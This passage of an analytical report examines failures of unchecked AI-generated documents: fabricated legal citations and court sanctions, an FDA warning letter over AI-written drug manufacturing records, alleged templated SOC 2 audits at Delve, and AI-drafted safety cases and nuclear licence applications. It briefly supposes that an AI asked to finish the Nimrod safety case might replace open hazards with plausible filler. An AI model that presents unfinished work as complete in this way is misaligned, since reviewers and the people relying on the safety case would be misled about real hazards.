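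Two federal judges also issued rulings that their staff had prepared using AI, then withdrew or replaced them in July 2025 after the parties pointed out errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case that contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that referred to statements by people who did not appear in the record. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against office policy, and Wingate said a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

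The rule that exposes lawyers to sanctions for what they sign does not apply to judges, so the immediate remedy was to correct the rulings. The explanations resemble Dietderich's in that a review process existed and should have caught the errors. But if someone can skip the review and the ruling can still be issued, a signature doesn't guarantee that the ruling was reviewed.

The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI to produce the citations, and the High Court did not accept her account of where they came from. It found grounds for contempt proceedings but chose not to begin them, and referred her to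 her regulator.

In the second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for accurate legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator as well. The solicitor had vouched to the court without knowing whether the research was sound, relying on the client who was paying for his expertise.

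*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior public prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The case apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

### After the error comes to light

How a lawyer responds to the discovery often affects the penalty. The table gives some of the US cases that Vaquill describes.

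| Case | The lawyer's response | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found the problem before the hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported | $110,204, the largest US figure involving a lawyer |
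| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Did not accept responsibility or answer the court frankly | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges said that candor might have led to a lighter penalty. Penalty amounts also depend on how many fakes there were and on the other side's legal fees, so they can't be used to rank the lawyers by carelessness. A lawyer who checked nothing and confessed at once may well pay less than one who checked most of the citations and then lied about the rest. The original mistake is usually inattention, but blaming an intern for it is deliberate deception, which courts can punish with more confidence because they saw it happen.

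Some lawyers correct a filing without reading the cases it cites. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which were real. To fix the filing properly, somebody would have had to read the cases, which he had not done the first time. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

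### Why courts find so many failures

The legal system is unusually good at exposing this kind of error, so these cases are not evidence that lawyers are more careless than doctors.

Anyone can check a citation in a court filing in a few minutes, often for free. Filings are mostly public, and a citation gives the case's name, court and year, and often the volume and page where the opinion starts. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that help with this. If the case doesn't exist, the lawyer can't defend the citation as a matter of judgement. There is no similar public source for checking the phrase "lungs clear" in a patient's record.

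Opposing lawyers also have a reason to check for fake citations, because exposing one can weaken the other side's argument, damage their standing with the judge, or end the case. The lawyers who find the problem may also be paid. One New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, after imposing sanctions that ended the case, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations in three filings and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In June 2026, David Boies, the founder of Boies Schiller, asked a judge to sanction a rival group of lawyers over what he called "significant citation defects", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Misuse Claims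 in FTX Litigation Roil Fight Over Settlement* (2026).

A judge can demand an explanation from the lawyer who signed a filing, and often records the answer in writing. That is how we know a lawyer in Wyoming signed a motion without reading it. Hospitals rarely question doctors in public about whether they read a note they signed.

### Why the number of cases is not a rate

No one can calculate a rate, because no one has counted all the filings that lawyers drafted with AI, including those that nobody challenged. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. As an invented example, suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs containing fake citations in a year. Opponents and judges notice 30% of them, and judges issue decisions about half of those, or 150. If opponents then buy checking software and the share noticed rises to 60%, there will be 300 decisions the next year, even though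 lawyers are no more careless than before.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. People without lawyers account for most of the US entries, but nobody knows how many filings they write with AI. Charlotin also covers the United States especially well because its court records are easier to get, so the American share of the list is weak evidence of whether American lawyers check less.

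A judge's opinion can omit even a well-known failure. Judge Glenn's April 23 opinion doesn't mention that Sullivan & Cromwell's first motion contained AI hallucinations. The failure is public because the firm's letter is in the court record. If opposing lawyers point out an error privately and the other side quietly fixes it, or if the parties settle first, there may be no public record of the error.

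The process is also much better at exposing false citations than unread documents. A lawyer who signs an AI-written brief without reading it will almost never be caught if every citation is right. As AI tools invent fewer cases, a larger share of unread briefs will have no false citations. A fall in Charlotin's numbers could therefore mean that lawyers are checking more or that their software is making fewer mistakes. Charlotin mostly favors the second explanation.

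Subtler errors are harder to expose. If a brief misdescribes a real case, the opponent has to read the case to find out, and may then disagree in good faith about what it means. If an AI draft leaves out the client's best argument, the only people likely to notice may be the opposing lawyers, who benefit from the omission and have no reason to mention it. Hicks lists arguments that subtly hurt the client among the mistakes AI makes, and the client is often the person least able to recognise one.

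Cases with no active opponent get less scrutiny. Sullivan & Cromwell asked for relief before the other side could respond. If nobody had appeared to object, only the judge and his staff could have caught the misquoted law. Someone facing a debt claim without a lawyer may not know how to look up the cases cited against them. An opponent who relies on AI may not check them either. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that one judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had been using AI.

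Most legal work never reaches a court. Lawyers write contracts, advice letters, wills, and reports on companies a client wants to buy, and usually only the people involved see them. A missing clause in a contract may not matter until the parties fall out years later. If a lawyer approves an AI-drafted will without reading it, a mistake may not surface for thirty years, when the client has died and can no longer explain what the will was supposed to say.

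## What happened when companies used generated documents to prove compliance?

Companies also write many documents to show regulators and customers that they follow the rules, and there is rarely an opponent with a reason to check them. Two cases became public in the spring of 2026. In one, an official inspection found that a small drug maker had relied on AI agents to write its manufacturing documents. In the other, an anonymous customer accused a compliance software company of supplying fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions in advance. The company has denied the allegations.

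### A requirement the AI never mentioned

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labeled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its factory over three days in October 2025. The FDA's warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), includes a passage on inappropriate use of AI.

The company had told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote its procedures and its specifications, which set the standards a drug must meet. They also wrote master production or control records, the recipes that a factory copies into the record for each batch. A mistake in a master record can therefore carry over into every batch made from it.

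The FDA told Purolea that a company using AI to help create documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. Purolea had not done so, and the FDA treated this failure as a violation in itself. The investigators also found that the company had sold its drugs without *process validation*, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specifications. When they pointed this out, the company replied that it didn't know about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

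If that is true, the problem was an omission, and someone could have compared every instruction in the documents with what happened in the factory and found nothing to correct. To notice the gap, a reviewer had to know from another source that the law requires process validation. Purolea seems to have learned the rules from the same AI that wrote its documents, so checking the documents against what the AI had told it would not have revealed the gap.

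If the AI had instead written "process validation completed on March 3", customers would still have received drugs made by the same unvalidated process, so the omission is as serious for patients as the false statement would have been. But the false statement would have been easier to catch, because people at the company would have known the work hadn't been done, and an inspector could have asked for the results.

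This limits what the FDA's remedy can do. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear the output. That person will catch only what they know to look for, and a reviewer who had never heard of process validation would have cleared these documents too. The letter also advises the company to hire a qualified consultant, which is probably more useful because the consultant wouldn't depend on the AI to know the rules.

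The company's explanation may be incomplete. The published letter doesn't name the AI product or reproduce Purolea's instructions to it. The agent may have mentioned validation in a passage that nobody read, or it may have done exactly what someone asked, if the request was for a procedure rather than a list of everything the law requires before a drug goes on sale.

It is also hard to tell how much difference the AI made. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory. Purolea had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. The FDA doesn't blame AI for any of this, and a company run this way might have skipped validation even without AI, using documents copied from a textbook. Purolea also misplaced its trust in an older kind of document, its ingredient suppliers' certificates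 of analysis. These report the suppliers' own test results, and Purolea had not established that the tests were reliable.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but unexpired products were still in distribution. The FDA asked how the company would verify that these products met their specifications.

### How a SOC 2 examination should run

A hospital that wants to store its data with a software company usually can't inspect the company's systems, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. The software company hires an accounting firm, describes its system, and signs a statement that the description is accurate. It also lists its *controls*, which are security measures such as nightly backups. The accounting firm then designs tests, collects evidence, records a result for each control, and forms an opinion. A Type II examination often covers several months, so a single screenshot of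 a laptop's settings isn't enough evidence.

Suppose the company says it backs up its data every night. The auditor might choose 25 nights from the period and ask for each night's log. If backups failed on 5% of nights, a random sample of 25 would include at least one failure 72% of the time. The auditor would report any failure as an exception and consider how much it matters.

The auditor must also be independent. A firm that ran the backups or wrote the company's evidence would have a reason to approve its own work.

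### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations. It advertised AI agents that would make a company compliant in days instead of months. In December 2025 someone emailed hundreds of its customers to say that Delve had left a spreadsheet of links to their draft audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who says their employer was one of those customers published *Delve*, a long analysis of the leaked files (deepdelver, 2026).

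A SOC 2 report has four main parts, and the writer alleges that Delve's template supplied nearly everything in them.

| Part of the report | Who should supply it | What deepdelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor, after testing | Delve's template contained the conclusion in advance |
| Management's assertion | The company | The company signed a standard text |
| Description of the system | The company | The company added a few paragraphs and diagrams to Delve's text |
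| Controls, tests and results | The company lists controls, and the auditor supplies the tests and results | Delve's template supplied all three, including the results |

According to deepdelver, some of the evidence behind the reports was also ready-made. Customers found forms already filled in with a risk assessment, three practice security incidents and the minutes of a board meeting, which they could accept with a few clicks. The writer's own company adopted minutes for a meeting that never happened. It had forgotten to enrol some existing employees in time, and the writer says Delve marked their security training and background checks as complete anyway.

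### What the leaked reports show

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, of which 259 were Type II. Deepdelver searched for one stock sentence about security software and found it in 493 of the 494 reports, or 99.8%. This is the most quoted figure from the analysis, and it is easy to misread as the share of text that was the same. The sentence comes from the description of the system, where companies often get help with the wording, so its repetition is weak evidence of what the auditors did.

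The test results are stronger evidence, because they are supposed to be the auditor's own work. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test how the company handles security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. All 259 also stated that no customer had left during the period and that people, roles and responsibilities had not changed significantly.

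Some of this could be true of many small companies over three months. But if each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, it would be only 7%. So at least some of these statements are very probably false, and nobody can have arrived at them by checking each company.

deepdelver also found that some customers' drafts contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final opinion before the customers had supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. One draft, apparently made to try out the software, was for a company called "g" and also had an auditor's report. Nobody seems to have signed it, so it shows only that the software could produce an auditor's report without any facts about a company.

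Drafts matter less if auditors later test the controls and rewrite the text. Deepdelver compared drafts with published reports and says that the wording was the same, giving two companies as examples. In the example described in most detail, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. Matching wording doesn't prove that the tests were skipped, because an auditor could have done them all and found every sentence of the draft correct. But that is hard to believe of reports that describe tests of things that didn't exist. Deepdelver's own company had no contractors and made no daily backups, yet the tests included sampling new contractors and inspecting evidence of daily backups, both with the result "No exceptions noted". Only Deepdelver's word supports this, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which company it was.

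In the Type II reports from Delve's usual audit firm, companies asserted that the examination covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but deepdelver says the tests covered only security. A customer could have noticed this without a leak by comparing two sections of a single report. In deepdelver's experience, though, quite a few large customers never opened the report and simply recorded that they had received one.

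### Delve's denial

Soon after the December email, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers in messages that deepdelver reproduces. He called the email's claims "falsified" and assured them that the validity of their audit reports was unaffected. He blamed human error for the exposed document, which he said contained links to draft reports. Delve also published an account of its process, in which it stated that no two audit reports were the same. According to deepdelver, Delve told one customer on a call that a draft is only a starting point and that every company in the business works this way.

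These statements predate the March analysis, so they aren't a response to its details. The claim about starting points would be a reasonable defense if the auditors then did their own tests. Software companies can legitimately help a customer describe its system, and an auditor can reuse a report's layout, but neither practice would justify writing the results before anyone had collected the evidence.

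No court or regulator seems to have published findings on the accusations. Deepdelver is anonymous, plainly angry, and on one side of a commercial dispute. Some of the post's claims about who knew what are based on little more than a name in a test file. The document comparisons are stronger evidence because other people could repeat them using the leaked files.

The writer's own account also gives reason to doubt the post's conclusion that Delve's customers acted in good faith. The writer's company knew that its new policies described security measures it didn't have, but adopted them because rewriting them would have taken too long. When Delve's software then gave false answers to a prospective client's security questions, the company said nothing because it hoped to win the deal. Other customers may have believed what they signed, but a manager who approves the minutes of a board meeting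 that never took place is doing more than failing to pay attention.

### Templates more than AI

Delve advertised AI, but deepdelver describes a product with almost none, made up mostly of forms pre-filled with standard text. If the accusations are right, they show that people can fake an examination on a large scale with ordinary templates, as the robo-signers did. They are not evidence that AI caused the fraud, and avoiding AI would not protect a company from it.

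The two AI features that the writer did use behaved in opposite ways. One answered about 70% of the questions in security questionnaires from prospective clients. It replied that the company centrally managed its employees' devices, regularly practised restoring backups and had commissioned a 200-hour *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break in. All of this was in the company's policies, but none of it was true. Because the AI had a source for these answers, they weren't hallucinations in the usual sense, and checking them against the policies would not have caught any of them.

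The other was a chatbot that advised customers as they filled in the forms. According to deepdelver, it flagged the evidence as insufficient more than half the time. The auditor passed the same company. This is only one customer's impression, but it suggests that a lack of technology was not what kept the problems hidden.

AI could make a similar scheme harder to discover. Deepdelver could show that the reports came from a template because they all left out the same word. If a language model had varied the wording and the results, exposing the scheme would have required an insider to say that the backups didn't exist, or someone to ask for the logs.

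### The accounting profession's response

US accounting firms that do this work undergo *peer review*, in which other accountants periodically inspect a sample of it. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's main body, changed its instructions to those reviewers in May 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The article doesn't mention Delve. It cites a February warning about promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports, so the institute was already worried about the practice before the March accusations.

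According to the new guidance, a single SOC 2 file is often too little to reveal the problem. Reviewers should also find out how the firm uses outside software, whether its timetables are realistic, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If something looks wrong, they may pull several examinations, often about five, led by different partners, and compare them with each other and with earlier years. If identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests show that the firm ignored each client's risks, the reviewer should class the work as "nonconforming". The firm may then receive a worse peer review report, and may have to change its procedures or pay outsiders to review completed work.

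The institute's staff also planned, from June 1, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early and help them choose which examinations to inspect. In some cases a specialist checks the peer reviewer's conclusions, which is sensible because peer reviewers can also sign off too easily.

Comparing five files should easily catch a firm that copies everything, since any two would match, but it is less likely to catch a firm that copies occasionally. If one examination in ten is a copy, a random sample of five will include two or more copies only about 8% of the time. The guidance also asks about timetables and reliance on software, and those questions would be useful even if every report had its own wording.

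Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms, and that accountants must stay objective and independent whatever tools they use. But a platform that sends an auditor hundreds of clients can also stop sending them, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid awkward findings.

Low prices add to the pressure. Deepdelver says a contact at one audit firm offered a SOC 2 examination and a second security certification for less than $2,000 in total. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work on both. Peer review can penalize an accountant who accepts such a job, but not the software company that arranged it.

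### Do teams that skip checks get fined more?

Surveys give a rough idea of how many companies rely on unchecked AI output, though the companies that pay for them often have something to sell. The most widely reported survey appeared in October 2026 and comes from Enhesa, which tracks regulatory changes for businesses. Enhesa's presentation *A new era in HSE compliance* describes AI tools as part of what the company offers, so Enhesa gains if customers worry about unreliable AI and want a more trustworthy supplier.

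EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that Enhesa surveyed 273 senior people in compliance, safety, legal and related jobs at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. About 40% of teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Wright's *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (2026) opens with the same figure. Among teams that skipped verification entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, nearly three times the 13% among other teams. Hodge's *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (November 2026) repeats this comparison.

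The EHS Today headline gets two things wrong. The figures measure how many teams reported a fine, not how large the fines were, and they don't show that skipping checks caused any fines. An overworked department may skip checks and also miss deadlines, keep poor records and overlook new rules, so it could be fined more often even if its AI never made a mistake. Companies that operate in more countries may also have more rules to follow and more reason to let AI handle them unchecked.

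A made-up example shows how workload could explain the whole gap. Suppose half of all overworked teams and a tenth of other teams get fined, regardless of how they use AI. If two thirds of the teams that skip checks are overworked, compared with 7.5% of the rest, then 37% of the teams that skip checks get fined, compared with 13% of the rest. That is a very large difference in workload, so I doubt workload explains everything. Skipping checks probably does cause some fines, but the survey can't show how many.

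The order of events is also unclear. Some fines may have come before the team used AI. A team might also start checking because it was fined, which would make the link between not checking and being fined look weaker than it is. The 37% figure may also be imprecise. If 30 of the 273 teams skipped verification entirely, 37% would be only 11 teams, and the true rate for such teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

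A more direct figure is the 56% of respondents who attributed a negative outcome they had experienced to unverified or incorrect AI output. But a negative outcome could be anything from an hour spent correcting a memo to a prosecution, and respondents may have misjudged the cause.

Estimates of how much compliance teams use AI also vary widely. In the Enhesa survey, 76% of teams ran AI across the whole compliance function or let it handle at least one core task on its own. Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (April 2026) found that about 30% of compliance teams weren't using AI and another 27% had used it for less than six months. More than 83% of its respondents reported some use of AI, but only about a quarter said their organizations had a strong framework for governing it. Enhesa's respondents all worked for large multinationals and answered different questions, so the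 surveys don't necessarily conflict. Neither survey examined any documents, and to show whether skipped checks lead to fines, survey questions would at least have to cover what each fine was for and whether the team had relied on AI for that decision.

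## Can a safety case written by AI be relied on?

Unlike a compliance report, which shows whether a company followed rules, a safety case has to show whether a particular aircraft, reactor or robot is safe enough to use, and no set of rules can settle that. AI can already draft large parts of a safety case in a day, and some of the drafts are useful. But so far researchers have mostly checked whether the claims link to a source, and a safety case can pass that test while leaving out a fatal hazard.

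### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes work in the rain". Evidence is a test result or other record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it.

Suppose a company makes a robot cart that carries medicines along hospital corridors. The company's main claim is that the cart is safe to use around patients because its engineers have identified three ways the cart could hurt someone and dealt with each.

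| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cart stops before it hits anyone | It detects a person 3 metres away and stops within 1 metre | Report on 200 braking tests |
| The cart doesn't tip over | It stays upright on slopes steeper than any in the hospital | Tilt test |
| The battery doesn't catch fire | It meets the fire safety standard | Supplier's certificate |

This looks convincing, but the company may have run all 200 braking tests on dry floors, even though cleaners mop the corridors every night. The certificate may be for an older battery, or may not exist. A reviewer who opened the documents could find these problems. But checking every row against its evidence might not reveal that a patient could trip over a parked cart, because no row covers that hazard.

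The judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams which claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a separate log, which may not fully support the claim. The cart's makers could truthfully make the same claim, because they never identified the parked cart as a hazard.

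### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official investigation, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design flaws that allowed this were decades old, and the plane's safety case, completed the year before the crash, should have identified them.

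BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

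The people who signed could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but the ministry's team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. According to Haddon-Cave, the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

The Nimrod case therefore involved both inattention and deliberate concealment, by different people. The review singles out eight people for their part in the safety case, three each at BAE and the ministry and two at QinetiQ. It also describes a widespread assumption that the plane was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the safety case into paperwork. This is a clear example of probative blindness, in which safety work increases people's confidence that a system is safe more than their knowledge of whether it is.

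BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators could only establish the most probable cause. But this uncertainty does not excuse leaving a fire hazard open or signing for reports that nobody had read.

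AI might have helped here, because the gaps were visible and a language model could have listed every unresolved hazard in seconds. But if someone had asked it to finish the safety case, it might have replaced each "Open" with a plausible sentence about inspections and maintenance. Reading the reports would then not have been enough to find the gaps.

### How often AI-written analyses hold up

A safety case depends on a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Chemical plants often use a method called HAZOP, in which engineers go through a drawing of the plant and ask what would happen if, say, the flow in a pipe stopped or the pressure rose too high. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write complete HAZOP worksheets from one drawing. All four scored above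 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote were valid.

These were older models, including GPT-4o, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between the two scores still matters, because a hurried reviewer is also likely to judge a worksheet by whether it looks like the ones experts write.

Other results are mixed. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, a study of an emergency braking system and an electricity system, found ChatGPT unreliable when working alone, but reports that with careful design it could outperform human experts. Research cited in *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that an earlier ChatGPT model listed. The faults can be easy to miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) mentions safety standards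 that don't apply or don't exist, and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write 70 cybersecurity *assurance cases* for a wildfire monitoring device. Assurance cases have the same structure as safety cases but can cover properties other than safety. The agent could search the manufacturer's technical documents, but 49 of the 356 pieces of evidence in the finished cases (14%) had no document attached.

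Ikhwantri and colleagues see the 49 as a useful sign of where the company's documentation is thin, which is reasonable if somebody follows them up. The other 307 had a reference, but the researchers did not check whether the documents were correct. The measure would count the hospital cart's dry-floor brake test as full support for its claim.

The team also trained a small model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on 24 pairs taken from an independent auditor's records. The only human judge was the product's manager, who co-wrote the paper. The manager rated the model's verdicts and explanations, not the assurance cases, and agreed with only 42% of the verdicts. European law lets manufacturers assess this class of device themselves, so there may be no outside assessor to notice a bad reference.

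None of these studies measured how many known faults practising engineers could find in an AI-written safety case. The nearest evidence comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), in which novices inspected requirements (statements of what a system must do) for signs of poor quality and were less accurate when they had a language model to help. Experienced safety engineers may well do better, but the medical experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that experience is enough.

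### Nuclear license applications

The case for using AI is strongest where paperwork takes longest, as in nuclear licensing. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides, puts the licensing effort of NuScale, a reactor developer, at seven years and $500 million around 2020. A presidential order now gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, 18 months to decide on an application. The head of Atomic Canyon, a company that sells AI for this work, told Axios that the NRC and the industry will need a lot of help to meet such deadlines (*AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025).

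The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool from the company Everstar had turned a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of a license application in one day, work that would normally take a team four to six weeks. The tool also listed information that was missing from its sources. An expert evaluated the result, and the department praised its "quality, rigor, and depth".

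Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives a more modest account. The expert considered the document consistent with "Revision 0", a first draft. A department spokesperson said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose operators normally keep a pressure between 50 and 60 units, and the safety limit is 80. If a draft gives 80 as the top of the normal range, a plant that followed it would have no margin between normal operation and the safety limit. The source documents would contain both 60 and 80, so checking that each number has a citation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

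This makes it hard to accept the department's description of the tool's output as "computed and verified, not inferred". The one-day figure also covers only drafting. If experts need three weeks to check the draft properly, the process is still faster, but by much less than the headline suggests.

In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory had a model draft 47 sections of the safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using the university's own documents. They told the model to insert a visible marker wherever it lacked evidence on a required topic, and it inserted 201 markers across 28 sections.

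The first draft also contained six unsupported claims about systems the reactor doesn't have, because the researchers had not yet told the software those systems were absent. They counted four critical factual errors as well. One section said the fuel was highly enriched uranium, but the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The software had retrieved general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor, so the false statement had a source. The software's automatic check might well have passed the statement, since the check only measures how closely a sentence resembles the retrieved passages.

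The researchers adjusted their instructions, redrafted nine sections and found no remaining unsupported claims. But they judged the drafts themselves, and by then they knew which errors to fix. The result doesn't show how many errors would get past a reviewer seeing a draft for the first time.

Still, the markers are an advantage because, as Mandelli and colleagues point out, a human author who lacks information may write around the gap in smooth prose. The software also found three inconsistencies between chapters, including two different figures for the reactor's rated power. Comparing every number across dozens of sections is tedious, and a tired engineer could easily miss a mismatch.

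The NRC uses AI itself. Its chief data officer said in June that the technology was shortening its review times (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). NRC slides show that the agency plans to use more AI in licensing and inspections in 2026. It seems to have decided less about what to require from applicants who use AI. The Energy Department's team was seeking a formal working group with the agency in April, and participants at an NRC workshop in September were still discussing "regulatory and technical considerations" for AI in nuclear work.

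### Whether engineers should write first

The Energy Department describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Siddique, an independent researcher writing about safety engineering in general, objects to having AI produce the analysis and people review it. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to look for similar hazards and to spend most of the time checking the listed ones. An engineer who thinks of something the AI left out may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

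In Siddique's illustrative calculation, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, together they find 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer does the analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90%.

These numbers are assumptions, not measurements, and the comparison is uneven because the 68% assumes that managers have cut the engineer's time by 40%, while the 90% assumes no cut. With the same cut in both cases, Siddique's formulas give 68% when the AI goes first and 67% when the engineer does. With no cut in either case, they give 70% when the AI goes first and 90% when the engineer does. In this model, having the engineer go first helps only if managers leave enough time to do it properly. That time may be hard to protect when the software's main selling point is speed.

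*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the optimistic case. If an engineer misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of hazards will get past both. Their mistakes are probably related, since an unusual hazard is hard for both to spot. But even an AI that caught three in ten of the hazards the engineer missed would reduce the share missed from 20% to 14%. This assumes the engineer still does a full analysis, and the paper recommends using AI alongside people rather than in place of them.

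Engineers write a safety case to understand their system as well as to find hazards. The cart's engineers might realise while writing the braking argument that they have never tested the cart on a wet floor. If AI writes the argument, they may never realise this, and they will know less about the cart when somebody later proposes a cheaper sensor. The evidence for this is thin, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* found that novices improved less between inspections if they had used a language model for the first one.

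People had similar worries about consultants long before AI. A British railway inspector told an earlier public inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave found that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted them short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices. AI removes most of the effort of padding, and a team can now produce hundreds of pages that none of its members has thought through.

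An engineer could instead write the argument and ask AI to attack it. Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for an objection that undermines a claim, such as "the floor may be wet" in the cart example. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes earlier work in which two safety experts reviewed AI-generated defeaters and agreed little about their quality. A team that uses such defeaters still needs to know its system well enough to decide which ones matter.

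## What do the rules require of the person who signs?

Most rules make signers responsible for a document's content and let them decide how to check it. Auditing and drug manufacturing are the main exceptions, because firms there must also record who reviewed the work and when. Regulators have begun to write rules specifically for AI, but in late 2026 several of the most detailed were still drafts, proposals or laws that did not yet apply.

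### Filings in US courts

The US lawyer's certification described earlier comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, must sign every motion and similar filing after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". According to the committee that revised the rule in 1983, relevant circumstances include how much time the lawyer had and whether they depended on a client or another lawyer for information.

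Nobody has to record the inquiry. A lawyer who read every cited case and one who read none can file identical papers.

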